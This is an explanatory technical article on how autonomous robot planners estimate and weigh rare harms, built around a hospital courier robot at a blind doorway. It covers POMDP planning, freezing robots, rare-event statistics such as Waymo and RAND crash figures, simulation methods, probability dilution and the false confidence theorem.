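# How autonomous robots weigh unlikely harms against their tasks

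## What a robot planner has to decide when harm is unlikely but possible

Autonomous mobile robots carry linen and medicines through hospitals, move stock around warehouses and drive on public roads. They work around people, so almost anything a robot does has a small chance of hurting someone. A robot's planner is the software that chooses its next actions by predicting what each would lead to. Its designers have to decide how it should treat an injury that almost certainly won't happen on any one trip but probably will happen if the robot makes enough trips.

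People have sometimes weighed these risks for the machine. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) describes how ground operators decided whether to correct the course of two Mars rovers before they entered the atmosphere. The operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a preset threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A courier robot in a hospital corridor has no operator to consult at every doorway, so its planner needs the probabilities and a rule for using them on board.

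### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a person behind a closed door. Harm is the injury or damage, and severity is how bad it is. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

These definitions follow ISO 12100, the basic international standard on the safety of machinery. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes matching definitions from the existing standard. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a newer draft of the revision, open for comment until 14 September 2026. The standard defines harm as injury or damage to health and does not cover damage to property. A machine-safety engineer would usually call the moving robot the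 hazard and a person's exposure to it a "hazardous situation". For a planner, it is more convenient to treat the hidden person as the hazard, because the planner cannot see that person.

The standard does not demand zero risk. The 2024 draft adds a definition of tolerable risk, the level that people accept in a given context under society's current values. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) argue in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* that risk cannot be reduced to zero even in principle. In their example, the ocean is a hazard that carries great risk for someone crossing in a rowboat and little for someone on a liner, but no safeguard removes the risk entirely.

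Kaplan and Garrick break a risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear engineers use to estimate the risk of a power plant, starts from the same three questions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Level 3 PRA Project* adds a fourth, which is how confident we are in the answers.

Sources disagree about whether to combine likelihood and consequences into a single number. The NRC page gives the traditional definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by consequences. Kaplan and Garrick call that misleading and prefer "probability and consequence". Suppose one action carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a crushing injury, and another a 1-in-10 chance of a bruise scored as a thousand times less serious. The two products are equal, but most people would still want to know which risk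 they faced.

### The courier and the blind doorway

A hospital courier robot is carrying a delivery down a corridor. It is approaching a doorway that its sensors cannot see into, and someone may be about to step out. The numbers that follow are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

There is a 1% chance that a person is behind the doorway. If someone is there, the robot has a 1% chance of striking them when it passes at full speed and a 0.1% chance when it passes slowly. The probability of a strike on this delivery at full speed is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The robot can also take a detour that avoids the doorway, or it can stay parked.

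| Option | Time to deliver | Probability of a strike if a person is there | Probability of a strike overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass at full speed | 60 s | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Pass slowly | 75 s | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Take the detour | 180 s | does not pass the doorway | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stay parked | never delivers | none | 0 |

Slowing down divides the probability of a strike by ten and adds 15 seconds to the delivery. Taking the detour instead of the slow pass divides it by ten again and adds another 105 seconds. Parking eliminates the remaining one-in-a-million chance of a strike but means abandoning the delivery.

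The table makes two important simplifications. It counts every strike as the same harm, although a slow robot would presumably hit less hard than a fast one. Its zero for parking covers only strikes by the robot, but somebody could still trip over the parked robot, and a patient could be waiting for what it carries.

### How a planner looks ahead

The standard model for choosing a sequence of actions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function, and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action, including the courier's 1% chance of striking a person who is there. The reward function gives a number for taking each action in each state, and the designer can make lost time and harm lower that number. "Markov" means that the next state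 depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot may meet, where a fixed plan is a list of moves written in advance. To find a good policy, the planner works backwards from the end. With *t* steps left, the value of a state *s* is

V<sub>t</sub>(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V<sub>t−1</sub>(s′) ]

where R is the immediate reward for action *a*, T is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It discounts later harms too. With γ at 0.99 per step, an injury 60 steps ahead weighs about 55% as much as the same injury now, which a designer may not have intended.

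An MDP assumes that the robot always knows the state. The courier does not, since the doorway hides the one fact that matters. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds what is missing: a set of observations, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the version that roboticists commonly use. In place of a known state the planner keeps a belief, which is the probability it currently gives to each possible state. The courier's belief about the doorway is 1% person, 99% nobody. The planner then runs a loop:

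1. **Belief:** start from the current probabilities of the possible states.
2. **Predict:** for each available action, work out the possible outcomes and their probabilities.
3. **Score:** weigh those outcomes, including what the robot could do after them.
4. **Act:** carry out the next step of the best option.
5. **Observe:** take in the new sensor readings, revise the belief by Bayes' rule, and go back to step 2.

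Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate a robot's belief about its location with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the robot west; a wall at either end stops it. At the start, the robot is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. Had it started in square 2, it would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing it is evidence that the robot started elsewhere. The belief becomes 10% for square 1 and 45% each for squares 2 and 4. After another move east, still without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 rises to 73.6%. Squares 1 and 2 remain possible because moves can fail, and the probability of square 1 is still 10%.

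This is why the planner keeps the whole belief. If it stored only the most probable state, it would record the courier's doorway as empty and leave the 1% chance that it is occupied out of the scoring.

POMDPs also treat acting on the world and finding out about it together, since most actions do both. A courier that creeps towards the doorway loses time but gains a view of the room behind it, and it can speed up again if the room is empty. The four options in the table leave this out because each one fixes the courier's behaviour for the whole passage in advance. A planner working through the loop could do better than the table suggests.

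Planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, because there are far more beliefs than states and each has its own tree of possible futures. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, recounts that roboticists long thought POMDPs impractical for this reason. Since the early 2000s, solvers that sample possible futures have made them usable on many realistic problems, though these solvers find good policies without guaranteeing the best one. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), for instance, a simulated robot crosses a hall full of people, with at most one second of planning per step. The planner has to infer which people are shy and avoid the robot, and which are curious and crowd round it. When it inferred that curious people were close by, the robot yelled and they backed off for a while. The robot reached its goal in all 50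 trials at each of five mixtures of shy and curious people, but it could still bump into people on the way, which the experimenters counted separately.

### Ignoring the harm, or never moving

A planner can go wrong by treating a rare harm as impossible. A courier robot that assumes a doorway is empty and drives at full speed strikes someone once in 10,000 deliveries. At 100 such deliveries a day, that is about once every 100 days on average, compared with about once every 1,000 days at low speed.

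*OcclusionCBF* (2026) demonstrates the mistake in a small hardware experiment based on a real accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. The experiment used two small wheeled robots with a wall between them. With a controller that ignored what the wall might hide, the first robot kept to its intended motion until the other appeared, then reacted too late and collided with it. With the controller under test, the first robot steered away from the hidden region before detecting anything and reached its goal. The hazard was always present in this test, so the result shows that ignoring it can lead to a collision, but not how much caution is justified when, as in the courier's case, the space behind the wall is empty 99 times in 100.

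The opposite mistake is to rule out any action that could cause harm. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, but they also point out that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. The courier would stay parked too if its planner compared only the worst possible outcome of each option, because full speed, low speed and the detour could all end in a strike. The planner would reject the detour as firmly as full speed, even though the chance of a strike is one in a million on the detour and one in 10,000 at full speed.

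Roboticists know a version of this as the freezing robot problem. In the original description, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), the surroundings become so complex that the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The same paper argues that performance suffers well before the robot stops. It cites one study in which performance worsened threefold at between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. A survey, *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), still treats freezing as a common failure of planners that learn by trial and error. The remedies it lists include predicting where a robot is likely to get stuck and rewarding it for moving more proactively, but it notes that they depend on reliable predictions of what people will do.

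Excess caution usually slows a robot down. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026), a robot patrolled a room where people were walking. The most conservative planner tried to keep the robot permanently inside a region where it could guarantee safety. The robot kept slowing and stopping, and had the longest completion times, 157.6 and 264.3 seconds. A variant without the long-term guarantee also kept the robot safe in these runs, and the robot moved more smoothly. But the runs covered only three patrol cycles, far too few to reveal a difference in rare collisions.

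Milder caution has a milder price. The robot in *GenerativeMPC* (2026) lowers its top speed from 0.25 to 0.10 metres per second when it classifies a nearby obstacle as a person. It took about 46 seconds to reach its goal in that mode against 32 at the normal setting, roughly 45% longer. (The courier's slow pass takes 25% longer than its fast one.)

Caution sometimes seems to cause no delay. In *Speed Maps* (2021), probably the closest real counterpart to the courier, a robot turned a corner that hid a bystander. With speed limits that varied along the route, it slowed before the turn, detected the person earlier and left more room. It arrived in 28 seconds, compared with 29.1 for a robot with one fixed limit. The comparison somewhat favours the variable limits, because they allowed 1.5 metres per second on open stretches, while the fixed limit was 1.0. Still, it suggests that a robot can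 slow down only where a hazard is plausible and make up the time elsewhere.

A planner can avoid collisions by freezing or keep moving at the risk of a collision, so a fair test has to record both failures. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) does this for robots in dense crowds. It counts an episode as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a collision. It also reports collisions per episode and the share of time the robot spends below a low speed threshold, so a courier robot that never left its bay would have no collisions but a freezing rate of 100%.

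### Four questions about the courier's numbers

To avoid both failures, the courier's planner needs the figures in the table and a way to act on them, both of which present difficulties.

- **Where does the number come from?** Somebody, or some model, has to supply the 1% for a person behind the doorway and the 1% for a strike. If a person is in fact there 5% of the time, the probability of a strike at full speed is 1 in 2,000.
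- **How does it change?** Footsteps behind the door should raise the 1%, and a clear view of an empty room should lower it. The planner has to know by how much.
- **How does it trade against the task?** The designer could put harm and delay into a single score. Alternatively, a chance constraint could cap the probability of a strike, or a strict order could let delivery time count only between options that are equally safe. These rules need not pick the same row of the table.
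- **Can anyone trust it?** One uneventful delivery says almost nothing about whether 1 in 10,000 is right. Even 10,000 deliveries at full speed would, if the figure were exactly right, pass without a strike more than a third of the time.

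## Where the probability of a rare harm comes from

In the courier's table, the probability of a strike at full speed is 1 in 10,000. A designer could get such a figure by counting strikes, multiplying the probabilities of the events that lead to one, or calculating how often the robot and a person would occupy the same space. The other common methods are simulation and extrapolation from near misses. Each method has its own weakness, and a designer will usually need more than one for a harm this rare.

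### Counting

The most direct method is to run the robot past the doorway many times and count the strikes. Often there will be none, which does not make the probability zero. If the probability of a strike is *p* on every pass, and the passes are independent, the probability of *n* passes without a strike is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95% upper bound. If *p* were any higher, a record that clean would turn up less than 5% of the time.

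The courier therefore needs about 30,000 clean passes to support a figure of 1 in 10,000, which takes 300 days at 100 deliveries a day. Supporting the detour's figure of 1 in a million takes 3 million clean trips, or about 82 years at the same rate. A single strike raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the courier would then need about 47,000 passes instead of 30,000. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the robot has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 passes without a strike, so its true risk must be much lower than 1 in 10,000 for it to pass the test reliably.

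Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

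Real fleets do have crashes, and proving a modest improvement takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, the figure is 215 billion. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a US House subcommittee that there was still no proven, practical way to establish the safety of these vehicles before widespread use.

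*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such models use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula above. It probably matters little for the 5 billion either, since a fleet would have about 43 deaths over that distance. But it matters for large improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the formula behind the 5 billion gives about 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

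Large improvements turned out to be the relevant case. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
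| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The top row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a very small count, but the gap is too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles to test the difference.

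Most of the difficulty is in estimating the human benchmark. Waymo takes crashes from police reports and mileage from state records for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It weights each area by how much Waymo cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them, but it doesn't correct the other two rows. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of crashes by total mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. The mileage records are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day.

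Waymo's method follows peer-reviewed work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but the company is still assessing its own cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, made its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had. IIHS counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

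A fleet rate is an average, which limits its use to a planner. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them by release would leave too few for each. The courier's planner needs the probability of harm at a particular doorway and speed, and it isn't practical to wait for another 30,000 passes after every software update.

### Multiplying along a chain of events

A strike usually requires several things to go wrong, and each of them may be common enough to measure. For example, the courier's 1% chance of hitting a person who is there might combine a 20% chance that the person steps out as the robot passes, a 25% chance that the robot then fails to stop in time, and a 20% chance that the person then fails to get out of the way (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.01). A few hundred observations could give a rough estimate of each probability, while counting strikes would take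 tens of thousands of passes.

The rule for a chain of events A, B and C is

P(A, B, C) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A, B)

where the bar means "given". The 25% has to be the probability that the robot fails to stop given that someone has just stepped out in front of it. Its failure rate in ordinary braking tests might be much lower.

Ignoring the conditions can make the estimated probability of harm far too low. Suppose the courier has two sensors, and each misses 1 person in 100. If the misses were independent, both sensors would miss 1 person in 10,000. But both may miss someone wearing a dark coat in a dim corridor. If the second sensor misses half of the people that the first one misses, both miss 1 person in 200, which is fifty times as many.

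A whole route is a longer chain. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, work out the probability that a robot fails to finish a path because it crashes or gets stuck. They call this probability the risk of the path, and it carries no severity. Their formula is

P(failure) = 1 − Π<sub>i</sub> Π<sub>k</sub> (1 − r<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>i</sub>))

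Here r<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>, …, s<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that cause *k* stops the robot at step *i*, given that it has completed every earlier step. The two products run over all the steps and all the causes.

Adding the probabilities, as many earlier planners did, can therefore overstate the total. Two steps with a 60% chance of failure each would add up to 120%, while the true figure is 84%. For small probabilities the error is negligible. Ten doorways at 1 in 10,000 each add up to 1 in 1,000, and the exact answer is smaller by less than a tenth of one per cent. The sum is never too low, so a designer can safely use it as an upper bound.

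The dependence on history is harder to handle. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a patch of mud on its way to a second patch. The mud on its wheels does little harm on clean ground but may leave it stuck in the second patch, so the danger there depends on the route it took. A courier that drove through a wet patch two corridors back might likewise need longer to stop at the doorway. Xiao and colleagues distinguish causes that depend only on where the robot is, such as a nearby wall, from those that depend on its last moves, such as a sharp turn. Mud on the wheels depends on the entire route, but their planner looks back only two steps, which is enough for walls and turns. Including the entire route would guarantee the best path but make the computation intractable.

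They tested the formula with a tethered drone in a staircase. It predicted a 71.4% chance of failure on one path and 57.5% on the other, and the drone failed on 8 of 10 flights on the first and 6 of 10 on the second. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because eight failures in ten flights are compatible with any true probability from about 44% to 97%. Testing the formula would be much harder with a courier that fails once in 10,000 passes than with a drone that fails on most flights. The probabilities for the individual causes were also rough empirical estimates, and the formula treats the causes acting at any one step as independent, which may not always hold, according to the paper.

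### Calculating the overlap

If the robot can see a person but is unsure exactly where they are, the planner can work from its estimate of their position. The estimate takes the form of a probability density f(x) over the person's position *x* relative to the robot. Let C be the set of positions in which the two bodies would overlap. The probability of a collision is then the integral of the density over that set:

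P(collision) = ∫<sub>C</sub> f(x) dx

Suppose the courier's estimated clearance when passing someone is 40 cm, and the error in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A collision would require an error of at least four standard deviations towards the person, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000.

This answer is very sensitive to the assumed error. If the standard deviation is 12.5 cm instead of 10 cm, the probability rises to about 1 in 1,500. The shape of the distribution matters just as much. If one estimate in a hundred has a standard deviation of 40 cm because of a sensor error, and the other 99 stay at 10 cm, the probability is about 1 in 620. A designer could check thousands of ordinary readings and still know little about the few that produce collisions. Greater uncertainty in the estimate raises the probability only up to a point, then lowers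 it, an effect called probability dilution.

In *Motion Planning Under Uncertainty with Complex Agents and Environments via Hybrid Search*, Strawser and Williams compare this kind of calculation with simulation. The integral is quick to compute if the planner assumes a Gaussian distribution, treats the robot as a point and uses a linear model of its motion. For a simplified car model with nonlinear motion, the Gaussian method estimated the probability of failure less accurately than simulating complete trajectories did.

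The integral covers a single instant, so it does not give the probability of a collision over a whole pass. Suppose the courier takes three seconds to pass the person and its planner checks for a collision ten times a second. Treating the 30 checks as independent would raise the probability from 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 1,050. But an error in the person's position probably lasts for the whole pass. If it does not change at all, all 30 checks share the same error and the probability stays at 1 in 32,000. Strawser and Williams deal with this by multiplying probabilities of success, each conditional on success at the previous step.

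Geometry is of limited use at the blind doorway because the planner has no measured position to put into f(x). The designer can assume a spread of positions for a hidden person, but the 1% chance that someone is behind the doorway has to come from another source, probably from counting how often people are there.

### Simulation

A simulator can run the passage far more often than a real robot could. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the designer draws the uncertain quantities at random for each run, such as where the person is and when the sensor notices them. The share of runs that end in a strike is the estimate. After *N* runs its standard error, as a fraction of the true probability *p*, is about

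1 / √(N · p)

Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes a million simulation runs, and estimating a probability of 1 in a million that precisely takes 100 million. That many runs can be done overnight if each takes little computation, but not while a robot is waiting at a doorway.

A planner needs far fewer simulation runs if it only has to compare plans. In *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (Mohammadi Kashani, John and colleagues, 2024), a coarse planner proposes several routes for inspecting underwater tanks, and a detailed simulator runs each route repeatedly with varying currents and visibility. The shortest route took 293 seconds on average and had the most variable timing. Another took 294 seconds with about a hundredth of the variance, so it was the better choice. The coarse planner could not have detected this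 difference in variance because its model had no currents or sensor noise. But detecting a large difference in the variability of travel times is much easier than measuring a collision probability of 1 in 10,000.

**Importance sampling** makes rare events cheaper to simulate. The designer deliberately makes the dangerous conditions common, then corrects for having done so. It works like this:

1. Write down the realistic probability f(x) of each set of conditions *x*.
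2. Choose a second distribution q(x) that makes the dangerous conditions more common.
3. Run the simulation with conditions drawn from *q*.
4. Give each strike the weight f(x)/q(x), which is small if *q* made those conditions too common. Runs without a strike count as zero.
5. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs.

As a formula, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ I(x<sub>i</sub>) · f(x<sub>i</sub>) / q(x<sub>i</sub>)

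where I(x<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if run *i* ends in a strike and 0 otherwise.

For the courier, a strike requires a person behind the doorway (1%) and, if someone is there, an unlucky combination of moves (another 1%). If *q* raises both probabilities to 50%, each strike has the weight (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004, and about a quarter of the runs will end in a strike. If 240 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 240 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.000096, close to the true 0.0001. The standard error is between 5% and 6% of the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 3 million runs to be as precise.

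The method goes wrong if *q* neglects one of the ways a strike can happen. Suppose a child might also run up from behind the robot, which adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a strike. The true total is then 1.5 in 10,000. If *q* produces the child only once in a million runs, a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly miss this case. The estimate will be near 1 in 10,000, a third too low, and its standard error will be misleadingly small. In the rare batch that includes the child, that one strike has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 5%. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how strikes happen before choosing *q*.

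**Adaptive stress testing** can help with that, because it searches for likely failures. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a person's next step or a burst of sensor noise. At each step, it receives the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability as a reward, which penalises less likely disturbances more. It also receives a large bonus if the run ends in a strike. Over many runs, the algorithm learns to cause strikes with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find. A strike that needs someone to sprint blindly into the corridor might have a probability of 1 in 100 million. One that needs only a normal walking pace and half a second of sensor dropout might have a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the search would favour it.

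The search gives the designer a plausible accident to study and perhaps fix, and a good place to concentrate *q*. It does not give the total probability of a strike, which also depends on how many different accidents are possible. A thousand different accidents at 1 in 10 million each are together ten times as likely as a single one at 1 in 100,000. If the search finds no strike, one may still be possible in cases it did not cover.

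Errors in the simulator carry over into the estimates from all of these methods. Running it a hundred times as often cuts the random error to a tenth but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. If the assumed 1% chance of a person behind the doorway is too low, the estimate will be too low by the same factor. Replaying real accidents avoids some of the guesswork. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but crashes between human drivers don't include accidents that only the software would cause.

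### Near misses and learned predictors

Near misses are much more common than strikes, so a designer can collect enough of them to fit a trend. One way is to record the smallest gap between robot and person on each pass, measure how quickly the count falls as the gap shrinks, and extend the trend to a gap of zero. Suppose that in 10,000 passes the courier comes within 20 cm of someone 25 times and within 10 cm five times. The count falls by a factor of five for each 10 cm closer, so the trend predicts one contact in 10,000 passes, even if the robot has not touched anybody yet.

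With counts this small, chance could easily have made the estimate very different. The same method would give about 1 in 28,000 if three passes had come within 10 cm instead of five, and about 1 in 3,900 if eight had. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, offers more flexible curves than a constant ratio, but they need more data to fit.

A deeper problem is that near misses and strikes may have different causes. The courier's near misses might all involve people it saw and braked for. If its strikes would involve people it never saw, extending the trend in gaps won't predict strikes, however many near misses the designer records.

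Waymo's figures show how far off such an extrapolation can be. In the human benchmark, about 1 in 18 injury crashes causes a serious injury or death (0.21 for every 3.77). Applying that ratio to Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles predicts about ten serious crashes over 271.3 million miles, but Waymo had about three. The extrapolation was too pessimistic here, but it could be too optimistic for a system that has fewer minor crashes than people do and a larger share of serious ones.

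A learned predictor estimates the probability of failure from the robot's sensor readings. Designers train it on real or simulated past runs, labeling those that ended badly. Once trained, it is fast enough to use while the robot is moving. It can also detect combinations of warning signs that no designer included in a chain of events.

The shortage of strikes is a problem here too. With one strike in 10,000 passes, a model that always predicts a safe pass is right 99.99% of the time, and useless. Designers often respond by training on a mixture with far more strikes, but the outputs are then much too high and need rescaling:

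real odds = output odds × (real odds of a strike / odds of a strike in the training data)

Suppose half of the training runs are strikes, and the model gives the present situation a 90% chance of ending in one, or odds of 9 to 1. The average odds of a strike on a real pass are 1 to 9,999, so the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 1,100. That is still about nine times the average. The model needs this correction because the courier would otherwise refuse to move. But designers must already know the average strike rate to make the correction, and they have to get that rate by counting. Calibration is how well the corrected probabilities match the actual frequency of strikes. A model trained in one hospital may also do worse in another, where the corridors and people's habits are different.

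### When the robot's action changes the probability

So far the hazard has mostly been something that exists whatever the robot does. In practice, the robot's action can affect whether the hazard arises as well as what happens if it does. Writing *a* for the action and *s* for the situation the robot meets, the probability of harm is

P(harm | a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | a) · P(harm | s, a)

The courier's table sets P(s | a) for a person behind the doorway at 1%, whether the robot passes quickly or slowly. But a slow robot spends longer in front of the doorway. If that gives people twice as long to step out, the benefit of slowing down falls from tenfold to fivefold. In some encounters with pedestrians, slowing down even raises the danger. Stopping can also raise the danger. Waymo's crash counts include collisions in which another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has stopped in the road.

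A planner therefore needs a separate estimate for each action, and data about one action may be a poor guide to another. Thirty thousand clean passes at full speed are good evidence about passing at full speed, as long as people keep behaving as they did during the test. But hospital staff who learn that the courier always stops for them may start stepping out without looking. The robot's own caution would then raise the 20% chance that a person steps out. A designer can only find this out by watching the robot work among people until they get used to it, and may have to start again after changing the planner.

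## Unknown probabilities and hazards nobody listed

Counting, simulation and the other methods all produce a number, even when there is little evidence for it, but they produce none for a hazard that nobody thought of. A planner treats "1%" the same way whether staff checked the room behind the doorway 2,000 times or a designer guessed.

Some of the uncertainty about the doorway is due to chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Even perfect records of how often people use the room would not show whether someone will step out on this pass. Not knowing the probability itself is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which data can reduce. If staff check the room 200 times and find somebody twice, the best estimate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If they find somebody 20 times in 2,000 checks, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to about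 0.6% to 1.5%.

Not knowing that an event is possible is harder to deal with than not knowing its probability. For example, if a planner's model of a corridor contains only "person" and "nobody", it gives zero probability to a patient's oxygen tube lying across the floor.

On a single pass, a well-measured 1% and a 1% averaged from rough guesses give the same probability of a strike. Over many passes, a large number of strikes is more likely with the averaged figure. Suppose the room's occupancy rate is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%, which averages 1%. Over 30,000 passes at full speed, the expected number of strikes is three, as it would be for a known 1%. But the chance of six or more is about 23% instead of 8%, because any error in the 1% figure applies to every pass.

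### Probability dilution

Suppose the courier's sensors place a person 2 m from the point it is about to drive through, and the two will touch if the person is really within 0.5 m of that point. The error in the estimate is a circular Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ along both axes. Calculating the overlap with the 0.5 m circle, as before, gives:

| Error (σ) | Probability of contact, person estimated 2 m away | Probability of contact, person estimated exactly in the way |
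| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 0.06% | 39% |
| 1.4 m | 2.3% | 6.2% |
| 2 m | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 5 m | 0.46% | 0.50% |

With a limit of 1%, the courier would drive on if the error were 0.5 m, stop if it were 2 m, and drive on again if it were 5 m. The vaguest estimate passes. This is probability dilution, and an approximation shows where it comes from. When σ is large compared with the contact distance R, and D is the estimated distance to the person,

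P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) · exp(−D² / 2σ²)

The exponential grows with σ because a less precise estimate makes it more plausible that the person is 2 m from the sensors' estimate of their position. The fraction in front shrinks because the same total probability is spread over a larger area, so less of it falls on the circle. The product peaks at σ = D/√2, which is about 1.4 m here.

The right-hand column is more worrying. With an error of 5 m, no sensor reading could raise the probability above 0.5%. If somebody were standing in the way, the 1% limit would stop the courier about 68% of the time with an error of 2 m and 28% of the time with an error of 3 m. With an error above about 3.5 m, it would never stop the courier.

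### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators routinely encounter dilution because satellites are metres across, while the errors in their predicted positions are usually hundreds of metres. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) calculated in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* that if the error is ten times the combined radius of two objects, the operator will always compute at least a 99.5% probability of a miss, even if the objects are about to collide.

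Some operators compensate by reacting to very small probabilities. A NASA group called CARA treated any collision probability above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that, for a head-on collision, this threshold triggers an alarm 91% of the time when the error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, and 65% of the time when it is twenty times. It never triggers one when the error is more than about 34 times the combined radius, or 170 m for two objects with a combined radius of 5 m. Lowering the threshold would catch more collisions, but the error differs between encounters, so each would need its own threshold to keep the rate of missed collisions constant.

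Dilution is sometimes correct. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide unless a badly controlled thruster pushes one of them in a random direction. A more variable push makes a miss more likely because it adds variation to the satellite's actual path. Recomputing the path from worse data also widens the spread of predicted paths, but it doesn't change where the satellite goes. The courier can meet both cases. A low probability of meeting someone at one spot may be right if they will wander about for the next ten seconds, since they could end up anywhere. But when someone is standing still in a dark corner, poor sensor data makes the courier less certain of their position without changing where they are.

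The false confidence theorem generalises the satellite problem. Let θ be the true value of something unknown, such as the person's position, and let *p* and 1 − α be any two levels short of 100%. If a method turns data into an ordinary continuous probability distribution for θ, there is always a false statement about θ that gets a probability of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction *p* of repeated measurements. The proof is short:

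1. The probability density has a finite peak. Choose a height η that the peak stays below in at least a fraction *p* of repeated measurements.
2. Draw a region B around the true position, small enough that its area times η equals α.
3. In those measurements, the probability of B is at most its area times the peak, so it is at most α.
4. Probabilities add up to 1, so "the person is outside B" gets at least 1 − α. That statement is false.

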